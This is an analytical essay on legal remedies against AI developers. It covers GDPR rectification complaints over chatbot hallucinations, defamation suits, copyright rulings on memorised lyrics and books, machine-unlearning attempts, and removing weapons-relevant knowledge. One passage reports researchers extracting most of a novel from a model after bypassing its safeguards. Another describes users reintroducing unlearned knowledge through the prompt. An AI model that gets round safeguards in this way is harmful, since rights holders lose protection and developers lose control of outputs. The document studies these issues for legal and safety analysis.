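### Accuracy and rectification under the GDPR

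Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay, taking into account what it uses the data for. Under the right to rectification in Article 16, a person can have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay and incomplete data completed, for instance by adding a statement of their own.

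The accuracy principle applies before anybody complains, but it requires only reasonable steps and allows erasure as an alternative to correction. Erasure is convenient for developers because a chatbot that gives no date of birth for someone can't give the wrong one. Article 16 concerns one person's data and does not mention reasonable steps, so a developer who receives a request has less room to argue that correction is too difficult.

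Both provisions cover a chatbot's answer about an identifiable person, even on the Hamburg commissioner's view that the model itself contains no personal data. It is harder to argue that the weights contain inaccurate data if the model made up the statement while answering. Someone also has to establish what is true. In *TU and RE*, the Court of Justice expected people to supply evidence that they could reasonably find, and by that standard a passport should be enough to prove a date of birth.

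### The two complaints against OpenAI

ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for Max Schrems, the founder of the privacy organisation noyb. Noyb's complaint did not name him, but Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) reports that he confirmed he was the complainant. Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the company replied that it could not correct the data. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him. It also did not disclose what data it held about him or where the data came from.

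noyb believes that ChatGPT lacked the date and should have told users so. If that is right, OpenAI's answer was partly correct, since the model held no particular date that engineers could change. But this doesn't explain why the wrong answers had to continue. OpenAI could have put the right date in the model's instructions, or blocked dates of birth in answers about Schrems and left the rest alone. Neither would have been perfect, but the choice was wider than blocking everything or doing nothing.

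noyb filed the complaint with Austria's data protection authority on 29 April 2024. The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records an attempt at conciliation in May and a reply from OpenAI in June to the request for access to his data, which noyb considered incomplete. In September the authority decided that the case was not Austria's alone. By January 2025 it had reached a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission, and noyb's list of AI cases still showed it as pending in autumn 2026.

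The other complainant, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, is a Norwegian with no public role. He asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story of the crimes was false, but ChatGPT had his home town and the number of his sons right. Holmen told the BBC, in *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, that he feared someone might read the answer and believe it. OpenAI replied to his complaint with what noyb's *Complaint* (2025) calls a "template-answer".

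noyb took his case to Norway's regulator in March 2025. It asked for an order that OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune its model to produce accurate results about him. It also asked the regulator to restrict the use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine. The request for fine-tuning assumes that further training can correct a model about one person.

By then ChatGPT was searching the web when users asked about people, and it had stopped telling the story. But noyb argues in *AI hallucinations* (2025) that the false data may remain in the system, and that Holmen could be sure it was erased only if the entire model were retrained. noyb lawyer Kleanthi Sardeli adds that companies can't simply hide false information while they still process it internally.

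That argument suits a false statement learned from a source better than an invented one. If ChatGPT made up the murders, the weights may contain no record of them, and a model retrained on the same data would have a similar tendency to guess. noyb makes a better point about conversation logs. It reports that OpenAI trains on conversations by default, so an invented story could enter the training data and a later model could learn it. News coverage could have a similar effect, because later models may train on articles that mention Holmen alongside the murders, even though those articles describe the story as false.

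Ireland's regulator had become the lead authority by June 2025, and noyb still listed the case as pending in late November 2026. There has been little other enforcement. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that a court in Rome annulled Italy's 2024 fine against OpenAI on 18 March 2026. The fine had been Europe's only final enforcement decision covering the period of ChatGPT's launch, and the violations the article lists concern matters such as transparency and age checks, not rectification.

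### Defamation suits

The usual remedy for defamation in the United States is money, so a court can decide a case without asking whether anyone can correct the model. That happened in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds, which Tedone (2026) sets out in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, that Walters had shown neither negligence nor "actual malice", and that he had shown no damage. Public figures must prove actual malice, which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is.

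On negligence, the court accepted expert evidence that OpenAI led the industry in trying to reduce errors. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot known to make things up, but the court held that accepting this argument would impose liability without fault, as Loeb & Loeb explain in *Walters v OpenAI LLC* (2025). Walters was not seeking damages by the end and had never asked OpenAI for a correction, so the case offers little guidance on what a company must do once somebody tells it about an error.

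More recent plaintiffs did complain before suing. Robby Starbuck, an American activist, sued Meta in April 2025 over a chatbot's false statement that he had taken part in the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* records a settlement four months later. Meta also hired him as an adviser on political bias in its chatbot, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. An adviser may help improve later models, but hiring one does not commit the company to correcting a particular statement.

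Starbuck then sued Google for $15 million over answers that falsely connected him with sexual assault, among other things. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that Google said the claims mostly concerned errors it had addressed in 2023 in an older chatbot, Bard. Starbuck alleges that he wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and that 22 false statements followed between 14 August and 17 October.

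In July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). A Delaware court must let a claim proceed at this stage if success is possible, and Adams considered it possible that the responsible staff knew about the statements and could have acted but did not. Google objected that Starbuck had not explained how Google could have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no binding authority that required Starbuck to explain this so early in the case. The parties may therefore have to produce evidence about what Google could have corrected.

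Because the threshold was low, Adams also accepted, for now, a Google chatbot's own statement that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. That is poor evidence, since the chatbot could have made up the number too.

The complaint attached to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) describes a different sort of error. An AI-generated summary in Google's search results stated that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the Minnesota solar company. According to the complaint, none of the four web pages the summary cited supported this claim, and the attorney general's own announcement named ten other parties. The system seems to have linked a real lawsuit to the wrong company.

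Wolf River claimed over $24 million in damages in a letter to Google, according to Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026). In January 2026 a federal judge returned the case to state court because Google had asked for the transfer too late. The ruling did not address whether Google had defamed the company or could prevent the statements from being repeated. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the company's claim is stronger because it alleges measurable economic losses.

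A German court has ordered a more direct remedy. Google's AI summaries had described two publishers as dishonest, apparently because the system confused them with other companies. *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* reports that the court ordered Google to remove the statements immediately or pay a fine. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that a similar answer had appeared on 10 February 2026, after the publishers sent a formal legal warning. The order concerns what users see, so Google could presumably comply by filtering the output, without changing the model's weights.

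It may be hard to prevent a false answer from returning in a reworded form. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes an October 2026 complaint by James Keene, an author whose story inspired a television series. He alleges that Google's summaries continued to include false claims about him into late September, long after he had told the company they were wrong. But Search Engine Journal reports that Google no longer shows a summary that falsely linked a musician called MacIsaac to criminal offences.

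### Five fixes for one false story

Suppose a chatbot has invented Anna Berg's prison sentence, and she asks the developer to put it right. A novelist and a city councillor share her name, and the councillor really did go to prison for fraud. The developer has at least five options:

| Fix | Effect on the false story about the vet | Effect on the other Anna Bergs |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the name | Blocks it whenever the answer contains her name | Blocks everything about them too |
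| Retrieval of a correct source | Replaces it if the search finds the right woman | Can give each woman her own description |
| Further training | Makes it less likely | May make the model deny the councillor's conviction |
| Model editing | Has no correct fact to insert | Probably changes answers about them too |
| Refusal to discuss private persons | Blocks it if the model classifies her as private | Protects private namesakes, but not the novelist or councillor |

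Users discovered the best-known name filter in late November 2024, when ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and ChatGPT was soon able to write it again. A few other names had the same effect, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT had invented a prison sentence for him. The filter stopped ChatGPT from repeating the false story, but also from giving a true account of him or of any other Brian Hood. A name filter takes little work to add and takes effect immediately, so it is useful for a few days while engineers look for something better.

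A narrower filter could block only answers that connect "Anna Berg" with fraud. This would not affect the novelist, but voters could no longer learn about the councillor's conviction from the chatbot. To tell the women apart, the filter would need details such as the vet's town and profession, and the user's question may not contain them.

Retrieval seems to have worked for Holmen, and it is the obvious fix for outdated statements because a search can find last week's news. For an invented crime, there may be no correct source to find, because web pages rarely record that a particular vet has never gone to prison. The system has to recognise that the pages it found don't support the story, and the errors about Wolf River and the German publishers suggest that it can fail to. A search for "Anna Berg fraud" will also return articles about the councillor, so retrieval could itself cause the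 false statement.

Further training could teach the model to answer that it has no information about a conviction. The training examples would have to describe the vet closely enough that the model still reports the councillor's conviction, and the developer would have to test questions about all three women. Training the model to decline to answer whenever it lacks information about a person would probably do more good. It would also help the many people who never find out what a chatbot tells others about them.

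Editing suits errors such as a wrong date of birth or employer, where a correct answer can replace the wrong one. It is less suited to an invented prison sentence, which has no correct date or length to substitute. ROME, the editing method described earlier, also uses the subject's name to locate the association to change, so an edit for one person would probably affect others with the same name. The usual objection to editing, that the old fact survives elsewhere in the weights, is less serious for an invented event because the model may never have stored it.

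Refusing to discuss private persons would probably have been the best fix for Holmen, since it could have prevented the story before he saw it. It doesn't help a public figure like Schrems, and it makes it harder for customers to find a vet's opening hours. It also depends on identifying the right person. If someone asks about Anna Berg and the chatbot assumes they mean the councillor, it may accurately describe the councillor's conviction to a reader who thinks it is about the vet. An answer that names the councillor's office and adds that other people share her name would reduce this risk.

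### Whether a lower error rate is enough

Developers tend to treat accuracy as a matter of making errors rarer. OpenAI told noyb that factual accuracy in language models "remains an area of active research", and it warns users that outputs may not accurately reflect real people. The law gives this position some support. The accuracy principle requires reasonable steps in light of the purpose of the processing, and a tool whose users are told to check its answers is arguably not meant as a reference book. The Georgia court gave OpenAI credit for its efforts and its warnings. Mealey's reports in *Google* (2026) that Google went further in January 2026, telling a federal judge in Illinois that its disclaimers meant ordinary users would not believe AI summaries conveyed facts. That argument is hard to reconcile with placing the summaries in a product people use to look up facts.

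noyb replies that a disclaimer can't cancel a legal duty. Its lawyer Maartje de Graaf argues that nobody may use a system to generate data about individuals if it can't produce accurate results. Taken literally, this would rule out every chatbot that sometimes makes a mistake about a person, which seems to demand more than "every reasonable step".

A better reply is that an average error rate doesn't show how often a chatbot is wrong about any one person. Suppose a chatbot answers ten million questions a day about named people, and its developer cuts the error rate from 3% to 0.3%. The chatbot still gives 30,000 wrong answers a day, and these may repeatedly be about the same people. Someone who shares a name with a criminal could get the same false answer nearly every time. Article 16 gives that person their own claim, however well the chatbot describes everyone else.

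The differences between models also weaken the developers' position. If one model guesses on 4% of the questions it can't answer correctly and another on 59%, a regulator could reasonably ask why the second model's developer hasn't trained it to decline more often. A more cautious model would also decline some questions it would have answered correctly, but that is a small loss when the question is whether a private person has committed a crime.

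Before anyone complains, the accuracy principle can probably require only that a model have a low error rate and be ready to decline to answer. Once someone shows that a particular statement about them is false, the developer of a hosted chatbot should have to do what it reasonably can to stop the chatbot from repeating the statement. If the model invented the statement, the developer can do this without finding a record of it in the weights or retraining the model.

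## Copyright remedies that require works to be removed from a model

A chatbot can invent a story about a person without holding any record of it, but if it can recite a novel, the text must have come from somewhere, and the novelist may argue that the model's weights are an unlawful copy. Copyright gives authors control over copying of their expression, but not of facts or ideas. Copying can happen when a company collects training data, when training fixes text in the weights, and when the model produces an answer. A demand to remove a novel from a model mainly concerns the weights, so premise 1 becomes the question of whether a model that can reproduce a work is a copy of it. Courts in London and Munich gave different answers a week apart in November 2025.

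### Two courts on whether a model is a copy

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and returned large parts of them word for word in answer to simple questions. The Munich court largely agreed on 11 November 2025. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court found that ChatGPT 4 and 4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and held that this kind of memorisation is reproduction under copyright law.

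OpenAI relied on an exception that allows companies to copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works for patterns. Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025) explains that the court applied the exception to copies made while assembling training data, but not to copies that training leaves in the model. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) concludes that training remains lawful under the ruling as long as it doesn't lead to memorisation.

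In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped a central part of its case during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom (Tobitt, 2025). It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but only if it was or contained a copy. Adde (2026) reports that, on the evidence in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained or stored Getty's photographs. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* quotes the judge's view that exposing the weights to infringing copies during training does not make the model an infringing copy.

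The two rulings conflict less than they seem. According to Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal*, Getty did not argue that the model was or included a copy of its photographs, so the London judge did not have to decide the legal consequences of a model being able to reproduce a work. The facts probably differed too. When Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tried in 2023 to extract 350,000 of the most duplicated training images from Stable Diffusion, they obtained only about 100.

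The two courts still differ in approach. Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* contrasts the London court's focus on the form of the stored data with the Munich court's finding that the lyrics could be identified precisely and objectively. The Munich approach is more convincing when a model can output a whole work, because stored data can contain a work without resembling it, as a compressed file of a novel does.

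Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that the Munich court used selected examples from one model to draw broad conclusions about AI training. This is a fair criticism of those conclusions, but it does little to show that the model had not memorised these particular lyrics. Other critics emphasise the user's role, since a user who types in half a song has supplied much of the result. That argument is weaker here because GEMA did not need long prompts.

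Neither ruling is final. OpenAI's appeal is pending in Munich, and Getty obtained permission to appeal in December 2025. Getty was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

### What would make an infringing model lawful again

*Like Company v Google* is the first generative AI case before the EU's Court of Justice. A Hungarian publisher complains that Google's chatbot Gemini used its online articles. The publisher relies on a separate right that EU law gives to press publishers and does not claim copyright in the articles (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

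Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges on the case, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026 (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). He considered the questions about training hypothetical, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He added that the text and data mining exception generally permits training, but warned that some of his views on these questions were provisional.

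His main advice, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), concerns articles that the chatbot retrieves from the web while answering. A chatbot is allowed to repeat the facts in an article, but it may infringe if it gets around a paywall, or if its answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if it has failed to take credible and effective measures against it. The publisher's example was a summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo reports that the summary, which described a pool the article never mentioned, probably fails the test.

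The opinion does not bind the judges and does not settle the status of memorised text. But together with the two national cases, it shows that the value of unlearning depends on why the law objects to a model:

| Reason for the objection | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| The weights contain a copy that someone can get out (the Munich ruling) | Making the text unrecoverable |
| The developer made the model by unlawful copying (Getty's argument) | Only a new model, trained without the works |
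| The chatbot's answers reuse the expression (Szpunar's opinion) | An effective filter |

The Munich standard, like the EDPB's test for personal data, is less demanding than full removal, because a model would comply if nobody could obtain the lyrics from it. Methods that resist relearning might eventually achieve that, though a filter alone would not.

Getty argues that a model can be an "infringing copy" without containing a copy of a work, if making the model in the UK would have infringed copyright. If Getty wins on this argument, unlearning could not help the developer, because later changes to the weights cannot alter how they were made.

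Both national cases are also limited by geography. The Munich court ordered OpenAI not to reproduce the lyrics and not to store them on infrastructure in Germany, so OpenAI could arguably comply by filtering the nine authors' lyrics and keeping its servers outside Germany. Taylor Wessing (2026) sees a similar gap in Getty's case, because Stability imports the weights into the UK only for the downloadable version of its model. The web version runs on servers abroad and would presumably fall outside the claim.

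### How much of a book comes out

Courts have to decide book by book whether a model contains a recoverable copy. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of the first *Harry Potter* novel and almost none of *Sandman Slim*. Under the Munich ruling, J. K. Rowling would have a good case that this model is a copy of her book, while Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, would have a poor one. This complicates lawsuits on behalf of thousands of authors, because evidence about one book proves little about another.

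*Extracting books from production language models* tested four commercial language models from 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening of a passage, asked it to continue, and measured how much of the book it reproduced in long, nearly exact stretches. They extracted 76.8% of the first *Harry Potter* novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without having to bypass any safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% after they bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 took many more attempts and refused to continue after 4.0%.

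These models are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current products. The figures do show that safeguards are separate from memorisation. GPT-4.1's low figure could mean that it had memorised less of the book or that OpenAI had trained it to stop reproducing the text, and a novelist testing the chatbot could not tell which.

A court would also need to decide how faint a trace can be and still count as a copy. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues' comparison with unseen text can detect traces far too faint for anyone to obtain the passage by prompting. Treating such a trace as a copy would stretch the Munich court's reasoning, which depended on users being able to obtain the lyrics. The one-in-1,000 threshold that Cooper, Lemley and colleagues used is a more sensible starting point, since a determined user could make a thousand attempts in an afternoon.

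### Injunctions, damages, licences and destruction

A copyright owner who wins in the United States has several possible remedies, and most of them don't require anything to leave the weights.

- An injunction orders the company to stop infringing. If the infringement lies in the chatbot's answers, a good enough filter could satisfy it.
- Damages compensate for the loss. The owner of a registered work can instead choose statutory damages, which usually range from $750 to $30,000 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.
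- A licence makes continued use lawful in return for payment, usually because the two sides agree on one.
- Destruction gets rid of the infringing copies and sometimes of the equipment for making more.

Under 17 U.S.C. § 503(b), a US court may order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of plates, moulds, film negatives and other articles that can be used to reproduce them. A copyright owner could therefore try to have a model destroyed without proving that it is a copy, by arguing that it can be used to reproduce copies, as a printing plate can. But a language model, unlike a plate, has many uses besides reproducing a particular work. Because the statute says "may", a judge can refuse to order destruction, and "other reasonable disposition" allows a milder order.

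When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked for the destruction of all GPT and other language models, and all training sets, that incorporate its works. Deleting a whole model is easy and avoids the technical difficulties of unlearning, but it would also remove everything the model learned from other sources.

The largest copyright settlement in an AI case didn't require works to be removed from a model. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors complained that Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, an American defence that allows some copying without permission, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files and the copies it had made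 from them.

The settlement did not require Anthropic to destroy, retrain or alter any model. It released only past claims, and none about what the models produce. Limiting the settlement this way was natural, since the judge had objected to the library and not to the training. It was also technically convenient, because engineers can find and delete a file.

### Precedents for destroying a model

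Orders to destroy models exist, but they come from consumer and children's privacy law. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and had kept photographs after promising to delete them when people closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photographs, the face data it had derived without users' consent, and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' photographs or videos.

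The second case concerned Kurbo, a children's weight-loss app owned by WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. The government alleged that the company had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission. In a 2022 settlement, WW and Kurbo agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms they had derived from it.

If a company could keep a model built with data it should never have had, it would lose very little by deleting the data. Model destruction (also called algorithmic disgorgement) takes away that benefit by removing the model too. It would also solve the problem in Yoon, Jun and No's example of the rival's mathematics solutions.

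These precedents are of limited help to a novelist. Both companies settled, so no court had to decide whether destroying the models was justified. The models served narrow purposes, and the improperly obtained data came from the companies' own users. Destroying a general-purpose chatbot because of one novel would be much harsher. A court would also have to decide whether its order covered later models trained on the first one's outputs.

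Destroying a developer's copy of an open-weight model can achieve almost nothing. Meta could delete its own copy of Llama 3.1 70B, including the *Harry Potter* text it memorised, but not the copies on other people's computers.

### Testing a removal order on one novel

Suppose a court orders a developer to remove a novel from a model without deleting the model. The developer still has the training data, so it finds every file of the book and trains a new model on the rest. This would remove those files in the strict sense, and most copyright owners would consider it a complete victory.

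The new model might still reproduce parts of the novel. A novel of 100,000 tokens divides into 2,000 passages of 50 tokens. If reviews, study guides and fan sites quote 3% of these passages often enough for the model to memorise them, it could produce 60 passages, probably including any famous opening lines.

The developer could delete those pages too, but many of them are lawful, since reviewers may quote a book and critics may attack it. A model trained without reviews of the novel would also be worse at discussing it, which would harm readers without helping the author much. The court would have to specify whether the forget set included a two-line quotation in a newspaper, a parody or a fan's rewritten ending. As Bogen and colleagues point out, no unlearning method can distinguish fair use from infringement, and even judges find the distinction difficult to draw.

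CommonCanvas, the image generator that learned to draw Mickey Mouse from people's personal photographs, shows that training only on licensed images may not prevent infringement. The photographers had licensed their pictures for reuse, including pictures taken at places like Disney World. But they couldn't license Disney's rights in the character, and a court could find the model's version too similar to Disney's. A developer who removed every official image of Mickey on Disney's orders might likewise end up with a model that can still draw him.

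Similarity is also difficult to filter for. The test for copyright infringement in the United States is whether two works are "substantially similar" in their protected expression, so an inexact copy can infringe. Bogen and colleagues explain that nobody has reduced this test to a formula that software could apply across different works. Copying a colour scheme may matter for one character but not for another. A filter that suppresses one drawing of Mickey Mouse may miss another, while a stricter filter would also block other cartoon mice.

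These difficulties are much smaller for the words of a novel. Software can compare an answer with the book and block any match longer than, say, 30 words, and it can also catch copies with a few words changed. The developer must keep the text to do this, but a novel is not a secret, so this matters less than keeping a list of private phone numbers. Such a filter would stop the chatbot from reciting the book, but it would not reliably stop a close retelling of the plot with the same characters. A court would have to judge whether such a retelling infringes copyright, because software can't.

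Removing the novel could also mislead a court about whether it caused the model to produce similar text. If a model retrained without the novel still produces such text, a developer might argue that the novel was never the source. Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning tempting but incorrect, because other copies and adaptations may remain in the data. If the retrained model no longer produces the text, that is also weak evidence that the novel was the source, because the difference could be due to the randomness of training.

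### The first attempt to unlearn *Harry Potter*

Researchers at Microsoft tried a cheaper route in 2023. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich set out to make Llama 2 7B forget the *Harry Potter* books without retraining it. Meta had used over 184,000 hours of processor time to train the model. Their method took about one hour:

1. They trained a second copy of the model further on the books, so that it became more inclined to mention Harry Potter.
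2. They compared the two models' scores for each possible next token. Tokens that scored higher in the second model were probably specific to the books.
3. They lowered the scores of those tokens and replaced distinctive names with generic ones, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts.
4. They trained the original model to predict the resulting generic text.

For each token, the new target score was

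generic score = original score − α × max(0, reinforced score − original score).

The reinforced score comes from the second model, and α sets how much a token's target is lowered when its reinforced score exceeds its original score. In an invented example, the token "Ron" has an original score of 8 and a reinforced score of 12 after "Harry's best friend is". With α = 2, its target is 8 − 2 × 4 = 0. If "Tom" has an original score of 5 and a reinforced score of 4, its target stays at 5 because its score did not rise, so "Tom" becomes the preferred answer.

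The modified model continued sentences about Ron and Hermione as if they were ordinary children, and its scores on general tests hardly changed. Eldan and Russinovich concluded that they had effectively erased its ability to produce or recall *Harry Potter* content. They released the model so that others could test it.

Adam Shostack's *The Boy Who Survived* tested the model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. In fewer than a dozen trials, its output repeatedly mentioned Harry Potter, and once traced the word "muggle" to the *Harry Potter* series, which it misattributed to Terry Pratchett. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, tested the model more thoroughly in 2024. The model did well on Eldan and Russinovich's own measure, but it answered questions about the books roughly as well as the original model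 did, and its activations held a similar amount of information about them. It had also lost some knowledge of related subjects.

The experiment therefore achieved suppression rather than removal, and the suppression was not very strong. Its aim also differed slightly from what copyright requires. Most of the tests measured knowledge of the story, such as who Harry's friends are, which copyright does not stop anyone from stating. A better copyright test would measure how much of the text the model can still produce, both before and after some further training. The measurement after further training is worth including because the passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* returned after the model was trained only on descriptions of the characters.

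### Promises to take music out later

By August 2026, AI developers' sales pitch to musicians was that they could take their music back out if they didn't like how the company used it, according to *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026). Chris Castle of the website MusicTechPolicy calls this promise practically a fiction. He launched a Machine Unlearning Research Hub, which collects research so that musicians can check such claims before they sign a licence.

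Castle's most useful warning is that a contract to leave a song out of "future training" does not require a company to change its existing model, and the company may go on selling that model's output for years. Evidence from language models supports his view that nobody should accept a claim of removal without proof. However, Houghton presents only the musicians' side and names no company that has signed such a contract. His conclusion that consent before training is the only real protection is too strong because it overlooks filters.

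Music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics, and in January 2025 the company agreed to keep the safeguards that filter lyrics out of its chatbot's output and to apply them to new models. The judge later refused to order Anthropic to stop training on the lyrics. Such filtering works for words because software can compare them with a list. A filter for a melody would be harder to build, since a model could reproduce the melody in another key, at another speed or on another instrument.

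Record companies have also found an alternative to unlearning, which is for the developer to retire its old models. When Warner Music Group settled with the music generator Suno in November 2025, Suno said it would introduce licensed models in 2026 and then retire its existing ones. Retirement gives musicians more certainty than a company's claim to have removed individual songs, and a hosted service can retire a model by switching it off.

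### Whether difficulty should excuse infringement

Rights holders argue that a company should not benefit from having made its copying hard to undo. In their view, the company chose to train on works without permission when it knew, or could easily have learned, that it couldn't remove them later. If that difficulty were a defence, the companies that trained on the most works would have the best protection. They also argue that the law doesn't demand the impossible, because a developer who can't remove a novel from a model can still license the novel, retrain the model or withdraw the model from the market.

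Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court recognised how hard it is to remove training data from a model but still required the provider to prevent further infringement. The firm expects companies to combine filters, internal rules, licences and retraining.

Developers reply that a remedy must be proportionate to the wrong. A novel of 100,000 tokens makes up about one part in 150 million of a training set of 15 trillion tokens. Destroying the model would deprive millions of people of a useful tool and waste everything it lawfully learned from other sources. If the training itself was lawful, as Alsup held and Szpunar generally accepts, the only wrong may be that the model reproduces the book, which a filter can largely prevent. American courts weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest before granting a permanent injunction.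 German law likewise rules out destroying infringing copies where that would be disproportionate.

The developers' figure for the novel's share of the training data is less persuasive than it looks, because a similar figure would apply to thousands of other authors' books. Each book is a tiny share of the data, but a model trained without any books would be noticeably worse. A judge who considered one author at a time would therefore always find retraining disproportionate, however many works the company had copied.

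Courts face a similar problem when somebody builds a house partly on a neighbour's land. If the builder made an honest mistake and moving the wall would cost far more than the strip of land is worth, a court may let the wall stand and award money. Courts are much less forgiving of a builder who knew where the boundary was. The same distinction would work reasonably well for models. The difficulty of removing a novel is a good reason not to destroy a general-purpose model that unexpectedly memorised it, but a poor excuse for a company that knowingly used pirated books, or that kept selling a model after learning that it reproduced them.

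Even then, a court has options between destroying the model at once and leaving it alone. It could order the developer to block the text with a filter immediately, leave the book files out of its next training run, and retire the old model by a set date. Developers replace their models often enough that this would usually cost much less than a special retraining. The author would have to wait for the old model to be retired, and quotations from the novel would remain in the data, but the developer could carry out every part of the order and an expert could check that it had.

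## Which knowledge would have to go to make a model safe

The 2024 interim International Scientific Report suggests that unlearning can help remove capabilities useful for making weapons, which assumes that somebody can specify what to take out (premise 2). A court that orders a developer to remove a novel can specify it by attaching a copy of the book, but a government that wants a model to be useless for making weapons has nothing comparable to attach.

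The February 2026 edition, now called the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), summarises the biological risk in terms of how models might help novices. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. How much a model helps depends partly on the novice, so no list of facts can fully describe that help.

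### Facts, skills and what a user gains

A fact is something a sentence can state, such as which family a virus belongs to. A skill is the ability to do a kind of task in new cases, such as working out why an experiment failed. The capability a user gains, often called uplift, is a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(the user succeeds with the model) − P(the user succeeds without it).

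A model's uplift is how much it raises a person's chance of success above what they could achieve without it, using textbooks, search engines and other models. If a beginner would succeed at a laboratory task 10% of the time with the model and 2% of the time without it, the uplift is 8 percentage points. Removing a fact that the beginner could find online in a minute would hardly change either number.

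Policymakers care about uplift, but unlearning methods work best on facts, because engineers can often find the documents that state a fact. A skill is harder to remove because a model learns it from patterns across a huge number of documents, most of them harmless. Bogen and colleagues see no obvious way to turn an open-ended aim, such as removing a model's understanding of how to make toxic molecules, into a task an algorithm could carry out.

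### Dangerous documents and ordinary science

Some virology documents, such as complete instructions for making a harmful virus, are dangerous by themselves. A developer can search for these documents and leave them out of the training data, and few scientists would miss them. Premise 2 holds about as well for them as it does for a phone number.

Most of the danger, however, comes from combining ordinary science that vaccine developers also need, such as general biology and standard laboratory technique. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, makes the same point about chemistry. A system that can reason like a PhD chemist will also understand dangerous materials, because both require the same competence.

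A developer doesn't have to remove everything a dangerous project needs. Suppose a project requires 20 pieces of knowledge, and ordinary textbooks cover 19 of them. Removing the twentieth could stop the project with little harm to medicine. This works only if there is no other way to get the same result, the model can't infer the missing piece, and the user can't find it elsewhere. Somebody would also have to identify these critical pieces, and a list of them would be so dangerous that a regulator could hardly publish it as a definition of compliance.

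### When the user supplies the missing text

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) points out that a user can reintroduce unlearned knowledge in the prompt, so the model may behave as if it had never forgotten it. The paper calls this ununlearning and concludes that even exact unlearning is not enough to control what a model does, so a developer would still need to filter content.

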